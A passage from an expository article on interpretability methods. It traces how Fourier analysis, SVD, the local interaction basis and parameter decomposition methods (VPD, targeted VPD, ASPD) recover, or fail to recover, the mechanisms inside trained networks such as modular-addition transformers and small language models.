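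The SVD has a similar problem. Suppose a network uses each frequency with its own strength $\alpha_k$, so that its output is $\sum_k\alpha_k\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. Unfolding this tensor along $a$ gives the waves $\cos(w_ka)$ and $\sin(w_ka)$ the same singular value, $\alpha_kp^{3/2}/2$, because adding 1 to both $a$ and $c$ leaves the output unchanged but rotates the two waves within their plane. If the strengths differ, the SVD therefore finds the plane for each frequency but can't single out the two waves within it. For $T$ itself, all the singular values are $\sqrt p$, so the SVD doesn't separate the frequencies either.

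### What a trained transformer learned

A table of correct answers doesn't determine how a network computes them. A lookup table with 12,769 entries would have the same $T$. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, therefore examined a one-layer transformer that they had trained on 30% of the possible sums modulo 113. It quickly memorised the training examples, but its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call such delayed generalisation grokking. According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network works as follows:

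1. The embedding turns $a$ and $b$ into sines and cosines at a few frequencies.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these to get $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$.
3. The output weights combine them with $\cos(w_kc)$ and $\sin(w_kc)$, so that the score for each answer $c$ contains $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$.
4. Adding up the frequencies gives the correct answer the highest score, because that is the only place where all the waves peak together.

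The network used only five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). An exact copy of $T$ needs every frequency, but a classifier only has to give the right answer the highest score. The matrix from MLP neurons to output scores had a rank of about 10. Approximating it with one sine and one cosine per frequency left an error below 0.55% of the matrix's norm. Five cosines explained 95% of the variance in all 1.44 million output scores. A CP decomposition of the sum of these cosines has 10 complex parts or 15 real ones.

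The ablations are the main evidence that the network uses these waves. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. Replacing the output scores with the fitted cosines also lowered the test loss, from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to $4.7\times10^{-8}$. The discarded part was therefore mostly noise left over from training.

### What the researchers had to know

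Factorising the output matrix would have shown about ten important dimensions, and perhaps which of them form pairs. But Nanda and colleagues found the waves by applying a Fourier transform, chosen because it suits addition. They also needed trigonometry to see that the products in the MLP layer add two angles. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a study of networks trained on other group operations, describes Fourier transforms as elegant but specific to modular addition.

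The wrong basis can hide a learned algorithm's structure, as modular multiplication shows. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that networks trained to multiply used all the Fourier frequencies about equally, and didn't attempt a full account of the algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this dense pattern to the choice of transform. Any nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of a suitable base, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, $2 = 3^2$ and $6 = 3^3$, so $2\times6 = 3^5 = 5$. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the embedding is sparse in the Fourier basis, and the neurons group by frequency.

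CP has an advantage here over a transform chosen in advance, because reordering a tensor's rows only reorders the entries of its CP vectors. Jennrich's algorithm would return the right waves from the multiplication table without zero, without being given the exponents. Someone would still have to recognise that those waves represent an addition of exponents, and the decomposition would describe the table rather than the network.

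Different learned circuits can also produce the same table. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that changing the training settings changed the circuit, and that one-layer MLPs used far more frequencies than one-layer transformers, about half as many as there are numbers. With 113 numbers, that would be 56 frequencies instead of five.

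### The local interaction basis

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tried to find the right directions without knowing the algorithm. Their local interaction basis combines PCA with gradients, which show how the next layer responds. It works backwards from the output:

1. Apply PCA to a layer's activations, drop directions with almost no variance, and rescale the rest to equal variance.
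2. For every input, calculate the gradient of each feature in the next layer with respect to each remaining direction.
3. Stack all these gradients into one matrix and take its SVD.
4. Use the right singular vectors as the layer's features, drop those that barely affect the next layer, and scale the others by their singular values.

The researchers then measured how strongly features in neighbouring layers interact, and deleted the weakest interactions to see how many the network could lose. On modular addition and on a small image classifier, the method isolated features that mattered more for the computation than principal components did, and the resulting graphs helped the researchers interpret the networks. However, the individual features were only about as interpretable as principal components. This is consistent with the algebra, since the method ends with an SVD and still doesn't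 determine the axes within a sine–cosine plane.

On GPT-2 small and a one-million-parameter TinyStories model, the features sometimes interacted more sparsely than principal components, but their interactions were still fairly dense and the features were no easier to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the method in its current form doesn't apply to large language models. They had deliberately assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions, so superposition could explain the failure, though the experiments don't isolate the cause.

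### Choosing parts by how rarely the network needs them

Parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{C}u_cv_c^\top + \Delta,$$

where the rank-one parts needn't be orthogonal, $C$ can exceed the rank of $W$, and $\Delta$ is whatever the parts leave out. To choose among the many possible sets of parts, the method looks for one in which the network needs only a few parts on any one input.

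The earlier two-mechanism example, with read directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, shows how this can select the right parts. Suppose the only inputs are $(0.8, -0.6)$ and $(0, 1)$, each of which triggers one mechanism. Each input then needs only one of the true parts, but both SVD terms. For $(0, 1)$, the SVD terms output $(0.4, 0.4)$ and $(-0.4, 0.4)$, which sum to the correct $(0, 0.8)$. The inputs provide information that the matrix alone lacks. If both mechanisms were active on every input, this argument wouldn't favour either decomposition.

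*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* sets four requirements:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few parts as possible on each input.
- Removing the other parts, fully or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each part contains as little computation as possible.

A second neural network, trained together with the parts, predicts an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every part at every token. The ablation test multiplies each part by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, then compares the altered model's predictions with the original's. This leaves a part with importance 1 unchanged and can scale a part with importance 0 by any number from 0 to 1. The remainder $\Delta$ always has importance 0.

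Testing every combination guards against a decomposition that is only a lookup table. Such a decomposition would have a separate part for each training text, fitted to give the correct output by itself, with all other parts declared unimportant for that text. Removing all the others at once would leave the output correct, but turning some of them back on would spoil it, so the lookup table would fail the stricter test.

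No one can test all the combinations, so VPD, the method in that paper, uses two kinds of sample. In one, the numbers $m_c$ are random. In the other, an adversary adjusts them to make the predictions as bad as possible. For a batch of $N$ tokens, the training loss is

$$\mathcal L = \tfrac12\mathcal L_{\text{adversarial}}+\tfrac12\mathcal L_{\text{random}}+\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_c\Big[s_c+\tfrac12s_c\log_2(1+s_c)\Big]+\gamma\,\mathcal L_\Delta,\qquad s_c=\sum_{\text{tokens}}g_c^{\,q}.$$

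The first two terms measure the change in predictions, and $\mathcal L_\Delta$ penalises a large remainder. The $s_c$ terms penalise importance. The exponent $q$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the optimisation problem is easier at first and the penalty later comes closer to counting the important parts.

The logarithm discourages parts that combine unrelated jobs. If one part is fully important on eight tokens, $s_c\log_2(1+s_c)$ is 25.4. Splitting it into two parts, each fully important on four tokens, reduces the total to 18.6, while the plain sum of $s_c$ stays at 8.

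### Recovering known parts

The attribution-based version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, from January 2025, made each part a full set of weights for the network, so storing 1,000 parts took as much memory as 1,000 copies of the model. The method also assumed that mechanisms add up linearly in the weights and that unused ones can be gradually scaled to zero without affecting the output. The paper calls it an empirical question whether networks beyond its toy models satisfy these assumptions.

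*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, from June 2025, replaced these parts with rank-one parts of single matrices, which need less compute, and tested them with random ablations. Parts that tend to be active together can later be grouped into larger mechanisms, but the paper left an explicit grouping method to future work.

One of its toy networks compresses five rarely active features into two dimensions, as in the pentagon example, passes the result through an identity matrix, and then reconstructs the features. The decomposition finds one part per feature in both the first and last matrices, more than an SVD could return. In the identity matrix, it finds two parts that are always active. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, point out that only the sum of such a pair is meaningful.

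A modular-addition network would probably raise the same problem, because the method works best when different inputs use different mechanisms. This network uses its five frequencies on practically every input, and every axis in a sine–cosine plane is inactive about equally often. A search for rarely needed parts could therefore find the plane in the output weights but not its axes.

In another toy network with 100 input features, parameter decomposition finds 100 parts in the MLP input matrix, one for each feature. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) uses a related method to split a network with known coefficients into ten rank-one subnetworks. Each subnetwork corresponded strongly to one input feature, and the coefficients calculated from the subnetworks' weights matched the true ones with $r^2 = 0.92$. The methods clearly recover known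 parts in these cases, but the features were designed to be separate and, in most cases, rarely active.

### A four-layer language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applied VPD to a language model with 28 million parameters outside its embeddings. Of the 38,912 available parts, about 10,000 were used, and each token required an average of 205. Doubling or quadrupling the number of available parts barely changed the number used. This is encouraging because dictionaries of activations often keep splitting features as they grow.

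The table shows how well the parts, without the remainder $\Delta$, reproduce the model. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Parts switched on | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random strengths for unimportant parts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

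With only the important parts, the model performs about as well as it did after an eighth of its training. These parts describe the model briefly, but they leave out much of what it learned late in training.

The evidence that the model uses these parts comes from interventions. One query part and one key part interact strongly at short distances in several attention heads. Deleting that query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while deleting other query parts had little effect. When the model had to close an angle bracket, deleting two MLP parts lowered the probability of the right symbol from 0.547 to 0.046, and much of the lost probability went to other closing symbols. These results support a role for the parts, but the researchers chose which behaviours to test.

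They also edited a part that responds to the first character of an emoticon, to make the model complete it as a surprised face. The edit worked, but a LoRA trained on 947 examples achieved the same goal with fewer side effects. The researchers describe this editing example as cherry-picked.

### Decomposing only what a task uses

In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey introduced a targeted version that looks only for the parts a model uses on chosen inputs. On those inputs, the rank-one parts have to reproduce the output while an adversary weakens $\Delta$. On ordinary text, $\Delta$ stays fully on and does the rest of the computation. The ordinary text is needed because a few prompts cover only a few directions in activation space. Without it, training would not constrain the parts along the remaining directions, and deleting the parts would have unpredictable effects on other inputs.

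On the toy network with 100 features, targeting three features recovered exactly their three parts. Targeting took about 500 training steps instead of 2,500 and needed as few as five slots for parts. For the 28-million-parameter model, targeting CSS, the language for styling web pages, used about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition. A model made only from the resulting 1,638 parts behaved fairly similarly to the original on CSS but broke down on other languages.

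A stricter test used a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. The model had memorised two common lines of code, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Deleting the parts specific to each line erased the completions with almost no effect on other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey then swapped the write directions of two pairs of parts, rescaled to match. As predicted, the model completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np". The swap is stronger evidence than the deletion because the training loss rewards parts that tolerate removal but does not involve swaps. However, they tried only these two pairs, and short memorised phrases are an easy case.

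### Does needing few parts identify the mechanisms?

Low-rank parts sometimes fail to recover a learned algorithm. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes a theoretical network with 64 circuits in which groups of eight can merge into a single rank-one part. If only one circuit is active at a time, merging doesn't increase the number of parts needed per input. The researchers also found signs of merging in practice, with some parts doing two unrelated jobs depending on whether their input is positive or negative. The logarithmic penalty is meant to prevent such merging, but the researchers say they have no general measure of a part's simplicity and don't claim their penalty is the best choice.

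Redundancy causes the opposite problem. If two mechanisms do the same job, one is enough to reproduce the output, so the method can miss the other. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy transformer that learned to copy a token twice, once in each attention layer, and their decomposition missed many of the redundant parts. They found preliminary signs of the same failure in the CSS decomposition, but not in the numpy and pandas one. If someone used the method to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, a missed copy would leave that knowledge in place.

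Repeated runs also produce different parts. Two full decompositions of the 28-million-parameter model from different starting points had average best-match cosine similarities of only about 0.5 for both read and write directions. Targeted runs agreed more closely. Vigouroux and Sharkey reply that some disagreement is harmless, since a mechanism of rank two or more can be split in many ways. The number of parts also depends on the choice of target. A targeted decomposition of the same model on the numpy and pandas prompts gave 77 parts, while the full decomposition used 1,708 on those prompts. The researchers attribute the difference to merging, because parts that always act together on the target text can become one.

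The ablation test is limited because some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts matter a great deal. After 20 steps of adversarial adjustment, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, but it reached 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320. The researchers argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. In a network with superposition, every inactive circuit adds a little noise, and an adversary can keep all the noise of one sign and delete the rest. That is a fair point, but they don't know how much robustness is enough, and they expect that better decompositions could be substantially more robust.

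### Cost and a rival method

Decomposing the 28-million-parameter model took 400,000 training steps, or about 13 billion tokens. The network that predicted importance had an internal width of 2,048, compared with the model's 768. The paper lists six settings that usually need adjusting for a new model, three of them extensively. With toy models, researchers can adjust these settings until the known parts appear, but the parts of a large language model aren't known in advance. The targeted version takes less compute, and its developers hope it will also speed up the tuning of full decompositions.

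Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that the weights allow too many decompositions and that the final output is too distant a training signal in deep models. Their method, ASPD, ties each rank-one part to a sparse feature of the activations and trains the parts to reproduce the output of their own matrix. To compare it with VPD, they decomposed one matrix in each of three models. A language model then saw four texts that activate a part and one that doesn't, and had to pick the odd one out, a task on which guessing would score 0.20.

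| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD with the local training signal | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

In Qwen, deleting the VPD parts that seemed most relevant to a feature was slightly less specific than deleting random VPD parts. With ASPD, deleting the parts that seemed most relevant was 6.7 times as specific as deleting random ones.

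This is serious evidence against VPD at larger scales, but it isn't conclusive, because VPD is sensitive to its settings and Cao and colleagues, who developed the rival method ASPD, chose them. ASPD also drops the requirements that the parts add up to the weights and tolerate removal in any combination, after Cao and colleagues found that training terms of this kind had mixed or negative effects on their scores. ASPD's parts are easier to interpret, but its training gives less assurance that they reflect how the model computes.

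Cao and colleagues also tested ASPD on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, the closest thing to a known algorithm in a language model. They found parts for duplicate names in head 3.0 and for induction in head 5.5. Both fed into inhibition head 8.6, consistent with earlier work. Deleting one pair of query and key parts from head 8.6 strongly suppressed its attention to the repeated name. But the match was incomplete. One part in head 5.5 represented "the token after a name" rather than "the token after John", which the circuit would require, and several parts with similar behaviour remain only partly understood.
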